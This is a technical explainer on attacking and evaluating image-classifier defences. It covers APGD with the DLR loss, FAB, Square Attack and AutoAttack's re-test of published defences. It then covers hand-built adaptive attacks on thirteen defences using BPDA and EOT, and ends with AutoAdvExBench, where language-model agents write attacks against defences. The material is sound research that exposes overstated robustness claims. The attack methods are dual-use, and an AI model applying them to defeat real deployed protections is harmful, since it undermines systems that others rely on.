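Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three fixed step sizes, on the 43 networks in their study with ℓ∞ budgets. Using the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The PGD version that most often did best left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, compared with 54.00% for APGD. The gain is less than a percentage point, but APGD requires no search over step sizes. Changing the loss as well lowered the average to 48.53%, so most of the improvement came from the loss.

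APGD did worse than fixed-step PGD mainly on networks where a step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that gradients on those networks are a poor guide, and that PGD with such large steps works as a kind of informed random search.

### Why the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

PGD usually raises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. With logits $z_i$, probabilities $p_i$ and correct class $y$, the loss and its gradient are

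$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y)=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y)=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, then $p_y-1$ and all the other $p_i$ are very close to 0. Networks usually run in single precision, which can't store a positive number much smaller than $10^{-45}$, so these factors can become exactly zero. The gradient and its sign are then zero for every pixel, so PGD stays at its starting point.

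A network can get into this state without becoming more robust. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes none of its predictions but makes the probabilities far more extreme. Suppose a four-class classifier gives the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct.

| | Logits 5, 3, 1, 0 | The same logits times 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.862 | 1, to machine precision |
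| Cross-entropy loss | 0.149 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷, stored as 0 |
| Factor on the correct class's gradient | −0.138 | −1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷, stored as 0 |
| DLR loss | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The last row shows the loss that Croce and Hein propose instead, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ is the largest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third largest. The original logits give (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and the enlarged ones give (300 − 500)/(500 − 100) = −0.5. The factor of 100 cancels, so the gradient with respect to the pixels stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is positive only when a wrong class has a larger logit than the correct one.

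The third-largest logit may look like an odd choice for the denominator. With the second largest, the ratio would be exactly −1 for every correctly classified image, and the attack would have nothing to climb. A similar problem arises when the attacker aims for one particular wrong class $t$, because $t$ may be the class with the third-largest logit. The targeted version therefore averages the third and fourth:

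$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

Vanishing gradients weakened attacks on a published CIFAR-10 network. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4% robust accuracy for a ResNet-110 trained with a new loss and without adversarial training. They had found that PGD on the cross-entropy loss worked badly against it, so they attacked their new loss instead. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, confirmed that cross-entropy PGD left the accuracy at 90.2%. When they divided the logits by a million and ran the same attack again, accuracy fell to 12.9% with a step of ε/10 and to 2.5% with a step of ε/2.

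Attackers already had a simpler alternative in the Carlini–Wagner loss, which is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the correct class's logit. In the example, it changes from −2 to −200 when the logits grow, but its gradient doesn't vanish. It still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient. Across the networks in the 2020 study, it was as much as 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

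### FAB

PGD and APGD search for any adversarial example within the budget ε. The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and the evaluator checks whether that change fits the budget. A single FAB run therefore gives robust accuracy at every ε.

Each iteration goes as follows:

1. FAB pretends that the logits change in straight lines around the current image. The boundary between the correct class $c$ and a wrong class $l$ then becomes a flat plane, at an ℓ∞ distance of
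$$\frac{|z_l-z_c|}{\lVert\nabla_x z_l-\nabla_x z_c\rVert_1}$$
2. It picks the nearest plane and finds the closest points on it to the current image and to the original image, keeping every pixel value valid.
3. It moves to a weighted average of those two points and slightly beyond, to get across the real boundary. The point closest to the original gets a small weight, which stops the attack from wandering off.
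4. If the predicted class has changed, FAB saves the image if it is the closest so far, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and carries on.

Finally, the attack briefly searches along the line between its best adversarial example and the original input for a smaller change that still causes a misclassification.

The distance in step 1 is the same ratio that Shafahi and colleagues used to analyse logit squeezing. Rescaling the logits doesn't change this ratio, so FAB produces the same output whether or not they are multiplied by 100. FAB also has no step size to tune. It reduced the Pang network's robust accuracy to 0.3% without any rescaling.

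FAB is stronger than PGD on some datasets and weaker on others. With 100 restarts for each attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein measured an average robust accuracy of 45.47% under FAB and 46.07% under PGD for ℓ∞ budgets. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, PGD gave the lowest accuracy in 13 of 15 comparisons and FAB in 3, including ties. FAB also takes more computation when there are many classes, because it needs the gradient of every logit. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version that works on the boundary with one wrong class at a time. The attack still succeeds if the image ends up in any other wrong class.

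### Square Attack

Square Attack needs only the scores the network gives each class. For an ℓ∞ budget, it first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in a stripe up or down by ε. It then picks a square at random, sets each colour channel inside it to a random shift of +ε or −ε, and runs the network again to get new scores. If the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class has shrunk, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another square.

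The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With AutoAttack's settings on a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image, they start at 29 pixels wide and end at 4.

Squares work well because most image classifiers begin with convolutional filters, which process small square patches. *Square Attack* tested this on an ordinary ImageNet network. Successful attacks averaged 73 queries with squares and 339 when the same number of changed pixels were scattered at random.

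Square Attack never computes a gradient, so misleading gradients don't affect it. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞ attacks. Under an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, its robust accuracy was 69.2% against PGD with one start, 36.0% against PGD with 100 starts, and 2.4% against a single run of Square Attack.

### Combining the attacks

AutoAttack fixes how long each attack runs:

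| Attack | Runs per image | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on the cross-entropy loss | 1 | 100 iterations |
| APGD on the targeted DLR loss | 9, one for each target class | 100 iterations |
| Targeted FAB | 9, one for each target class | 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave out 990 on ImageNet. Testing an image that withstands every attack takes about 1,900 gradient computations and 7,800 forward passes.

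Targeting wrong classes one at a time is worth the extra runs. An untargeted attack moves toward whichever wrong class is closest at each step, and it may fail to reach that class even when it could have reached another. On datasets other than MNIST, nine targeted runs of APGD with the DLR loss reduced accuracy further than five untargeted runs did on 35 of 36 networks.

Croce and Hein chose attacks that work in different ways so that a defence that defeats one is less likely to defeat them all. Large logits can stall the cross-entropy attack but have no effect on DLR or FAB. If the gradients are useless, Square Attack, which doesn't use them, may still succeed. Different attacks can also succeed on different images even if their overall success rates are similar.

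### The 2020 re-test

Croce and Hein collected networks from recent conference papers and other published defences. The 49 deterministic ones, which always give the same answer to the same image, covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Of these, 43 were trained for ℓ∞ budgets and 6 for ℓ2. They used the original networks where they could get them and otherwise trained new ones with the original authors' code. They attacked the full test set, except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images.

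AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for every network but one. The median fall was about 4 percentage points, but the fall was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. Some of the published figures came from only part of the test set, which could explain a small difference but not most of these falls. The largest fall was on an MNIST network, from a published robust accuracy of 64.25% to 0%.

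The drops in robust accuracy also changed which methods looked best. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, four of the five networks with the highest published robust accuracy scored lower on re-testing than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which scored 44.04%. The highest published figure fell from 68.7% to 36.45%. The networks that scored best on re-testing used adversarial training or a variant of it, and the top two on CIFAR-10 also used extra training data.

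The sample probably makes the field look better than it is. Several authors didn't reply to requests or couldn't supply a network or code, so the defences hardest to check were the most likely to be missing.

Croce and Hein also tested defences that add randomness, in nine combinations of network and budget. These defences required some changes to the suite. For each APGD step, they averaged 20 gradients so that the random noise partly cancelled, and in Square Attack they evaluated each change by its average effect over 20 passes. They dropped FAB from the combined result because it stops at the decision boundary, where a little randomness can restore the correct class.

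Robust accuracy was below the published figure for all nine randomized models, by more than 10 points for seven and more than 25 for three. One model's accuracy fell from the published 47.6% to 9.92%. Cross-entropy was the better loss for attacking these models, probably because it keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the image is first misclassified, which moves the image further past the decision boundary and makes it more likely to stay misclassified when the network's randomness changes.

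### Five regularisation methods before and after

The re-test included the local linearity regulariser (LLR) of Qin and colleagues, the curvature regulariser (CURE) of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and TRADES, by Zhang and colleagues. It also included two methods with more unusual designs.

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, change how the training attacks are made. Their attacker works on a whole batch of images at once and tries to move the network's features for the attacked batch as far as possible from those for the clean batch. The distance between the batches is

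$$\mathcal{D}=\min_{T}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,\big(1-\cos(f_i,f'_j)\big)$$

where $f_i$ are the features of clean image $i$, $f'_j$ those of attacked image $j$, and $T$ is the cheapest way of matching one batch to the other. The network then trains on the attacked images with their correct labels.

Zhang and Wang generate the training attacks without using the labels, because an attack based on the label can leave a pattern in the image that reveals the class. They describe the effect as adding a regulariser to the ordinary loss, where the regulariser depends on all the images in the batch together. This is no longer the min-max problem of adversarial training, because the attacks aren't chosen to raise the classification loss as much as possible. The network may therefore never be trained on the most damaging attacks.

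*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) introduces JARN, a method that trains a classifier without adversarial examples. If you plot the gradient of the loss for each pixel, an adversarially trained network's gradient looks a little like the original image, whereas an ordinary network's looks like noise. JARN trains for this resemblance directly. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real images from gradients, and the classifier is penalised when the discriminator succeeds. This requires one additional backward pass through the two networks, which is much less computation than running PGD.

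The theory behind JARN is weak. Chan and colleagues cite a theorem that uses a linear approximation of a network to set an upper limit on its robustness, based on how well its gradient lines up with the image. A better match raises that limit but doesn't itself make the network more robust. They tested JARN with FGSM and fairly short runs of PGD, and reported 98.1% accuracy on MNIST against 40-step PGD. The 2020 re-test didn't include JARN, and the best MNIST network in it kept 93.96% accuracy.

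The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for all five methods. The budget is 8/255 except for TRADES, where it is 0.031, or about 7.9/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Published robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% | +0.03 |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% | −3.35 |
| CURE | 83.11% | 41.4% | 38.50% | −2.90 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% | −23.96 |
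| JARN | 93.79% | 15.5% | 0.26% | −15.24 |

Feature scattering's published robust accuracy was about 4 points higher than that of TRADES, but under AutoAttack it was 16 points lower. Anyone choosing between them from their original papers would have picked the less robust method, and its higher clean accuracy would have made it look better still.

A careful evaluator who used only the cross-entropy loss could still have arrived at the inflated figure published for feature scattering. APGD on that loss left the network with 64.42% robust accuracy, higher than the 60.6% that Zhang and Wang reported. In a separate comparison, cross-entropy PGD with 100 iterations and five restarts left between 57.31% and 67.38%, depending on the step size. Switching APGD to the untargeted DLR loss lowered the figure to 48.96%, and targeting each wrong class in turn lowered it to 37.29%, more than 20 points below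 every cross-entropy result.

However, a single run of the black-box Square Attack lowered accuracy to 59.12%, further than white-box APGD on the cross-entropy loss did. This was a warning sign, because the white-box attack is normally stronger. It was stronger against TRADES, where accuracy was 55.28% under cross-entropy APGD and 59.43% under Square Attack.

JARN, by contrast, could be broken without a new loss. A stronger run of the standard attack, APGD with cross-entropy, cut its accuracy to 2.06% on its own. Croce and Hein had to train this network themselves from the released code, so their copy may differ from the original. Still, an accuracy of 0.26%, or 26 images in 10,000, suggests that image-like gradients are a by-product of robustness and that training a network to have them doesn't make it robust.

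LLR is the only one of the 49 networks that didn't lose accuracy, because Qin and colleagues had already tested it thoroughly. They ran PGD for 200 steps from 20 random starts against each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 180 runs and 36,000 steps per image. This is about 19 times as many gradient computations as AutoAttack uses. AutoAttack's result was within three images of theirs.

Qin and colleagues had also run this attack on the published TRADES network and measured 52.58%. LLR was therefore ahead of TRADES by 0.23 points under their attack and behind by 0.24 under AutoAttack. The two networks have different architectures, and the budgets differ slightly, so it is safest to call this a tie.

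CURE's accuracy relative to adversarial training hardly changed in the re-test. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reported it 4.4 points below adversarial training under 20-step PGD, and in the re-test it was 5.5 points below the network of Mądry and colleagues. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group aimed more to study why adversarial training works than to beat it. Their curvature penalty, which measures how much the loss gradient changes between an image and a nearby point, made the network far more robust than ordinary training had. An evaluation that overstates robustness by a few points can still support a claim of such a large improvement.

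### How badly each attack fails alone

APGD with the targeted DLR loss was the strongest single attack on most of the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks. For 45 of the 49 models, it alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. FAB did so for 39, cross-entropy APGD for 21 and Square Attack for 17. Square Attack's 17 included all nine MNIST networks, on which it was the strongest of the four attacks or tied for strongest.

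The attacks' worst results matter more than their average ones, because an evaluator with a new defence doesn't know in advance which kind it is. This table shows the network on which each attack fell furthest behind the best of the other three.

| Attack | Network | Accuracy under this attack | Accuracy under the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | Pang and colleagues, ResNet-110 | 89.48% | 0.00% |
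| APGD, targeted DLR | Xiao and colleagues | 32.34% | 20.44% |
| Targeted FAB | Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 20.44% |
| Square Attack | Pang and colleagues, an earlier ensemble | 88.55% | 0.01% |

Croce and Hein put Square Attack's largest shortfall at 70 points, roughly the gap on JARN. The gap was 88.5 points on the ensemble in the table, but that result comes from their appendix, where they tested a smaller budget of 0.02. With or without it, three of the four attacks can overestimate robust accuracy by more than 50 points, so a paper that reports only one of those three could be describing a network with no robustness.

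Even the DLR attack, whose error never exceeded 12 points, would have greatly overestimated the Xiao network's robust accuracy.

Combining the attacks reduced accuracy less on networks trained in the standard ways than on those whose accuracy had fallen furthest. TRADES kept 53.08% accuracy under the full suite and 53.10% under the DLR attack alone, a difference of two images. A variant of adversarial training by Jianyu Wang and Haichao Zhang kept 29.10% under its strongest single attack and 26.93% under all four, because the attacks broke partly different sets of images.

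### A minimum test

Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", not as the strongest possible attack. It takes little enough computation to run every time and leaves researchers no settings to choose. Croce, Hein and others later built a public ranking on it. However, AutoAttack's figures are still only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and there were already signs in 2020 that they could be loose.

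AutoAttack nearly matched the strongest existing attacks on well-studied networks. It left the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with 88.50% robust accuracy, while the best white-box attacks had already reduced it to 88.13%. For TRADES, AutoAttack's 53.08% was half a percentage point higher than the result of Qin and colleagues' much longer attack, though their slightly larger perturbation budget may explain part of the difference.

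The gap was much larger for k-Winners-Take-All, a defence by Xiao and colleagues that makes a model's outputs jump suddenly as the pixels change. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.50%. Croce and Hein then ran Square Attack with twice as many queries and ten restarts, and the accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

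## Adaptive attacks on thirteen published defences

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every network, whereas an adaptive attack is designed for one defence. Its designer reads the defence's paper and code, works out what is stopping the usual attacks, and changes the loss, the gradient or the search procedure to get around it.

Researchers quickly began testing their defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, estimates that authors tested almost none of their defences this way in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences in 2018, they found only two that didn't rely on masked gradients. These were adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and a close relative of it, which kept 15% at about half that budget.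 In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published guidelines warning against the common shortcut of showing that a defence neutralises adversarial examples made for the undefended network, which doesn't measure robustness against an attacker who knows the defence is there.

By 2020, most authors were attacking their own defences. To test whether those attacks were adequate, Tramèr and his co-authors built an attack by hand for each of thirteen published defences and bypassed all of them.

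### Getting a usable gradient

Two techniques recur in this work. The first deals with defences that include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to decide how to change the picture.

Athalye and colleagues get around this with the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A network computes its output in a forward pass, layer by layer, and its gradient in a backward pass in the opposite order. The attacker leaves the forward pass alone but, on the backward pass, replaces the awkward step $g$ with a smooth function that does roughly the same thing. Rounding leaves a picture looking much as it did, so the simplest replacement is a function that does nothing at all:

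$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker rounds the picture, computes the network's ordinary gradient at the rounded picture, and uses that gradient to change the original. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. The attacker also has to limit the smooth replacement to the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack failed completely on one defence and was many times less effective on another.

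The second technique deals with randomness. If a defence shifts or masks the picture differently each time, a single gradient describes only one random draw, and the next draw may point somewhere else. Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average output instead. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so for random transformations $t_1,\dots,t_n$ the attacker can use

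$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Mixup inference blends the input with randomly chosen pictures and averages the network's outputs. An attack on it has to do this averaging inside each step. The adaptive attack in the original paper instead ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy. Averaging the results of several failed attacks mostly produces another failed attack. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD through the blending step itself and reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The same network without the defence had scored 42.5% in the original paper, so the blending had added almost no robustness.

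### The thirteen defences

All thirteen papers had passed peer review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that each illustrated a distinct idea, and if two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they took only one. They reported on every defence they picked, which rules out selective reporting, but because they chose the sample for variety, the results can't be used to estimate what share of all defences would fail. Twelve of the thirteen author teams replied and confirmed the results.

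The table lists seven of the defences, all tested on CIFAR-10. The "earlier attack" is the one in the original paper or, for ME-Net, a reproduction of it.

| Defence | How it works | Budget | Earlier attack | Hand-built attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Sets all but the largest outputs of each layer to zero | 8/255 | 50.7% | 0.16% |
| New loss by Pang and colleagues | Pulls each picture's features towards a fixed centre for its class | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% |
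| Ensemble diversity | Combines networks trained to differ in how they score the wrong classes | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | Gives each class a binary code and trains one network per bit | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Picks the class whose own detector gives the highest score | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |
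| Mixup inference | Blends the picture with others and averages the outputs | 8/255 | 57% | 43.9% |

The other six include several detectors, which try to recognise and reject adversarial examples, and one defence for speech recognition. The attacker needed a median change of 46 units on a 65,536-unit scale against the speech defence, compared with 41 against the undefended system.

Tramèr and colleagues write that almost all of these papers had already included adaptive attacks. But according to their own case studies, three of the thirteen contained no such analysis, so at most ten did.

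### Why the earlier tests fell short

Some of the mistakes were as basic as those in the logit pairing papers. The ensemble diversity paper used ten steps of PGD, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps lowered it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three random starts to 7%. A different attack broke the remaining images. It starts from a heavily distorted, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, and after a few repeats accuracy was 0%. The original paper had listed many attacks, but three of them were close variants of PGD, so when one failed the others were likely to fail too.

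Other tests attacked only part of the defence. One method, which compressed each image before classifying it, had a reported accuracy of over 75% on MNIST against an attacker who could change 55 pixels. That was implausible, because changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit. When Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack on the compression and the network together, it needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

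Bugs also affected some results. One paper reported that PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% with another loss, although the two success rates usually differ by only a few percentage points. The code had omitted PGD's sign operation. Without it, the steps are proportional to the gradient, which is often below $10^{-5}$ when the network is confident, so the attack barely changed the input. The defence itself used the same faulty PGD, detecting adversarial examples by counting the steps needed to change the prediction.

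The code for the error-correcting defence took a logarithm and then an exponential, which cancel mathematically but make the computed gradients unstable. The paper included a recommended check, a plot of accuracy against the size of the budget, and cited the fall in accuracy as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, where it should have been much lower because every picture can be turned into the same grey square.

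Authors often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues partly blame the attack literature, which usually describes only the attack that finally worked and not how it was developed. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers, which made failures much easier to diagnose. If an attack that adds four loss terms together fails, the problem could be any of the terms or the balance between them.

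### A loss that tracks success

An attack can also fail because it optimises the wrong loss. Gradient masking makes a suitable loss hard to maximise, but in several of the thirteen papers the attack could reach the highest possible loss and still not fool the defence. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent.

The clearest example comes from asymmetrical adversarial training, which trains a separate detector for each class. The classifier picks the class whose detector gives the highest score $h_i(x)$, and rejects the picture if even that score is low. The authors' adaptive attack raised

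$$L(x',y)=\max_{i\neq y}h_i(x')$$

the highest score among the wrong classes. This seems reasonable, but suppose the detectors give 4 to the correct class and 1 and 0 to two wrong ones. If the attack raises every score by 5, they become 9, 6 and 5. The loss has gone up from 1 to 6, and the classifier still gives the right answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead took each wrong class $t$ in turn and raised

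$$L_t(x')=h_t(x')-\max_{i\neq t}h_i(x')$$

In the example, this value stays at −3 when all the scores rise together, so the attack gains nothing by raising them all. Once the target class was ahead, the attackers raised its score further so that the classifier wouldn't reject the picture. The attack lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%, with the defence set to reject 5% of clean pictures. The attackers had expected this defence to hold, because its design gave no sign of gradient masking and its authors seemed to have done everything right. Doubling the steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, so the remaining robustness is probably mostly real.

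Detectors make this problem worse, because an adversarial example must be misclassified and also pass the detector. *The Odds are Odd* proposes a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the logits shift too much. The paper reported catching 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. PGD examples stand out because the network is abnormally confident on them, and examples from attacks that seek the smallest change stand out because they are so close to the decision boundary that noise pushes them back across it. The paper also tried PGD with EOT, which makes adversarial examples that survive noise, but the loss still rewarded excessive confidence.

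Tramèr and colleagues dropped that loss. They picked an ordinary picture $x_t$ from another class and minimised

$$\lVert z(x')-z(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

where $z$ gives the logits. An attacked picture whose logits match those of a normal picture has normal confidence. The detector caught 17% of these attacks in one version and 10% in a more elaborate one that uses ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, it caught none.

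### Worse than adversarial training alone

Many authors combine their method with adversarial training and report that the combination does better than either method alone. For several of the thirteen defences, the combination did worse than adversarial training alone.

Adversarial training is only as good as the attack used to generate its training images. If a method added to the training stops that attack from finding the altered images that fool the network, the network never learns to handle them. The reported robust accuracy still looks good if the evaluation uses the same weakened attack.

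ME-Net with adversarial training kept 50% accuracy when the attack used BPDA alone. Averaging 40 gradients at each step reduced accuracy to 32%, while the same architecture keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone. ME-Net's adversarial training had also used BPDA, but without the averaging. The 37% for asymmetrical adversarial training is also below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

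The added ideas can still have some value. When Tramèr and colleagues removed ME-Net's random masking and attacked the underlying classifier, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, even though it had not been trained on adversarial examples. Training on damaged images seems to have made the classifier itself slightly robust.

### k-Winners-Take-All

The worst loss came from the defence that had already given AutoAttack trouble. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replace the usual activation function, ReLU, with

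$$\phi_k(\mathbf{y})_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } \mathbf{y}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ is the whole output of a layer and $k$ is a fixed fraction γ of its length. The strongest reported results come from keeping a tenth of the outputs.

If a layer has four outputs and keeps the two largest, the values 5, 3.01, 3.00 and 1 become 5, 3.01, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture lowers the second value to 2.99, the layer passes on 5, 0, 3.00 and 0, and the next layer receives a very different input. Over many layers, the loss breaks into small plateaus with jumps between them, and the gradient describes only the plateau the picture is on.

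Xiao and colleagues did this to destroy the information that white-box attacks use. They prove that jumps become denser as layers get wider. They also argue that the network can still learn, because different training images mostly activate different outputs and the jumps average out when the loss is summed over all the images.

Xiao and colleagues reported that their defence raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to 50.7%, from 43.6% with ReLU. They also checked for a common warning sign, a black-box attack that is stronger than the white-box ones. Adversarial examples made for an independently trained copy of the network left its accuracy at 67.2%, so the black-box attack was weaker. But transferred examples are a poor test, because two networks trained from different starting points can differ a great deal internally. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best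 transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Xiao and colleagues didn't try a black-box attack that queries the network directly.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the correct class's logit lead over the other classes near a clean image. The lead stayed flat, jumped, and stayed flat again, all within changes of 0.1% to the image.

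They therefore estimated the slope over a much wider area. At each step, the attack drew 20,000 random changes in opposite pairs, with a standard deviation equal to the budget. It used the network's responses to each pair to estimate the direction in which the loss rose on average. They describe comparing the network's outputs at these points, but their printed formula averages gradients there. The description is more plausible, because gradients taken on the plateaus would miss the jumps between them. A hundred steps take about two million evaluations per picture, compared with fewer than 8,000 forward passes for AutoAttack.

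| Network | Published | AutoAttack | Hand-built attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, adversarially trained | 52.4% | 18.50% | not tested |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 50.7% | not tested | 0.16% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 13.1% | not tested | 0% |

The published and AutoAttack figures use a budget of 0.031, close enough to the hand-built attack's 8/255, or 0.0314. But AutoAttack ran on a DenseNet-121 and the hand-built attack on a ResNet-18, so the difference between 18.50% and 0.16% doesn't isolate what the hand-built attack added. The published and AutoAttack figures in the first row may also come from different networks, because the DenseNet-121 in the AutoAttack re-test had 79.28% clean accuracy, while Xiao and colleagues list 81.6% for the one that scored 52.4%.

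Still, AutoAttack's figure was too high for the network it tested, since a longer run of Square Attack had already lowered it to about 8%. In the second row, replacing the activation function reduced robust accuracy from roughly 40% to almost zero, which is enough to show that the defence doesn't help.

### The alternative to softmax cross-entropy

Pang and colleagues also changed one component, in this case the training loss. Their network $g$ turns a picture into a list of features, and each class $i$ has a fixed centre $\mu_i$. Training pulls the features of each picture towards the centre for its class, and the network then predicts the nearest centre:

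$$f(x)=\arg\min_i\lVert g(x)-\mu_i\rVert_2$$

The original evaluation ran standard attacks using the negative distances as logits and the cross-entropy loss. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was near 0 and the rest were near −200. Gaps that large make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as Croce and Hein had also found. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%, so the attack needed a different loss.

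They then ignored the probabilities altogether. The network simply picks the nearest centre, so the attack took each wrong class $i$ in turn and minimised

$$L(x)=\lVert g(x)-\mu_i\rVert_2^2$$

The attack reduced accuracy to below 0.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. It did not require any of the original paper's extensive theory about the choice of centres.

AutoAttack did just as well here, reducing the robust accuracy of a ResNet-110 trained with this loss from a published 31.4% to 0.00% at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues don't name the architecture they attacked and start from a different figure, 24%, so the two tests may have used different networks, but both attacks reduced robust accuracy to essentially zero.

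### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Their informal rule is that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They also note that AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and that it only partly succeeded against two that they had broken completely.

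The published AutoAttack and hand-built attack results for those four defences are closer than this suggests, with a large gap only for k-Winners-Take-All. Both attacks reduced accuracy to roughly zero on the loss by Pang and colleagues. Both also reduced it to 0% on ensemble diversity, although the hand-built attack used half the perturbation budget, 0.01 instead of 0.02. On ME-Net without adversarial training, AutoAttack left 18.2% accuracy and the hand-built attack left 15%. On the adversarially trained version, AutoAttack left 26.3% and the hand-built attack left 32%, so AutoAttack was stronger there if ME-Net's authors gave both teams the same network.

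AutoAttack's more serious limitation is that it can't run on many defences. Five of the thirteen involve detecting adversarial inputs, and AutoAttack can't search for an image that both fools the classifier and evades the detector.

The informal rule is sound for a fixed attack, but it doesn't rule out a program that builds a new attack for each defence. Some of the thirteen needed little more than a search over settings. For example, larger steps, more iterations and more restarts cut the robust accuracy of ensemble diversity from 48% to 7%. A program that also tried different losses and ways of estimating gradients might well have found the attack on k-Winners-Take-All, since every part of that attack already existed. Only a program that can read the defence could find a redundant logarithm in its code, or write a loss that covers a classifier and its detectors together.

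### Language models as attackers

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break defences for image classifiers. The model gets a defence's source code, optionally the paper describing it, a working version of the defended classifier, 1,000 test images and a limit on how much each image may be changed. It can write and run any code, and must return altered versions of the images that stay within the limit. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

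To find defences, the team filtered 612,495 papers automatically down to 1,652, and then by hand to 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. They could run only 46 of the 211. The others usually failed because their code depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. The benchmark includes 51 implementations from those 46 papers and another 24 from a self-study course, which rewrites published defences in clean, simple code as exercises.

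Asking a model to write an attack in one go never worked, even with eight attempts. The team then built an agent that works through four stages, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, got this far on the 51 research implementations:

1. It got the defence running in a standard form for 31 of them.
2. It obtained gradients for 22.
3. It got a single-step attack to work on 13.
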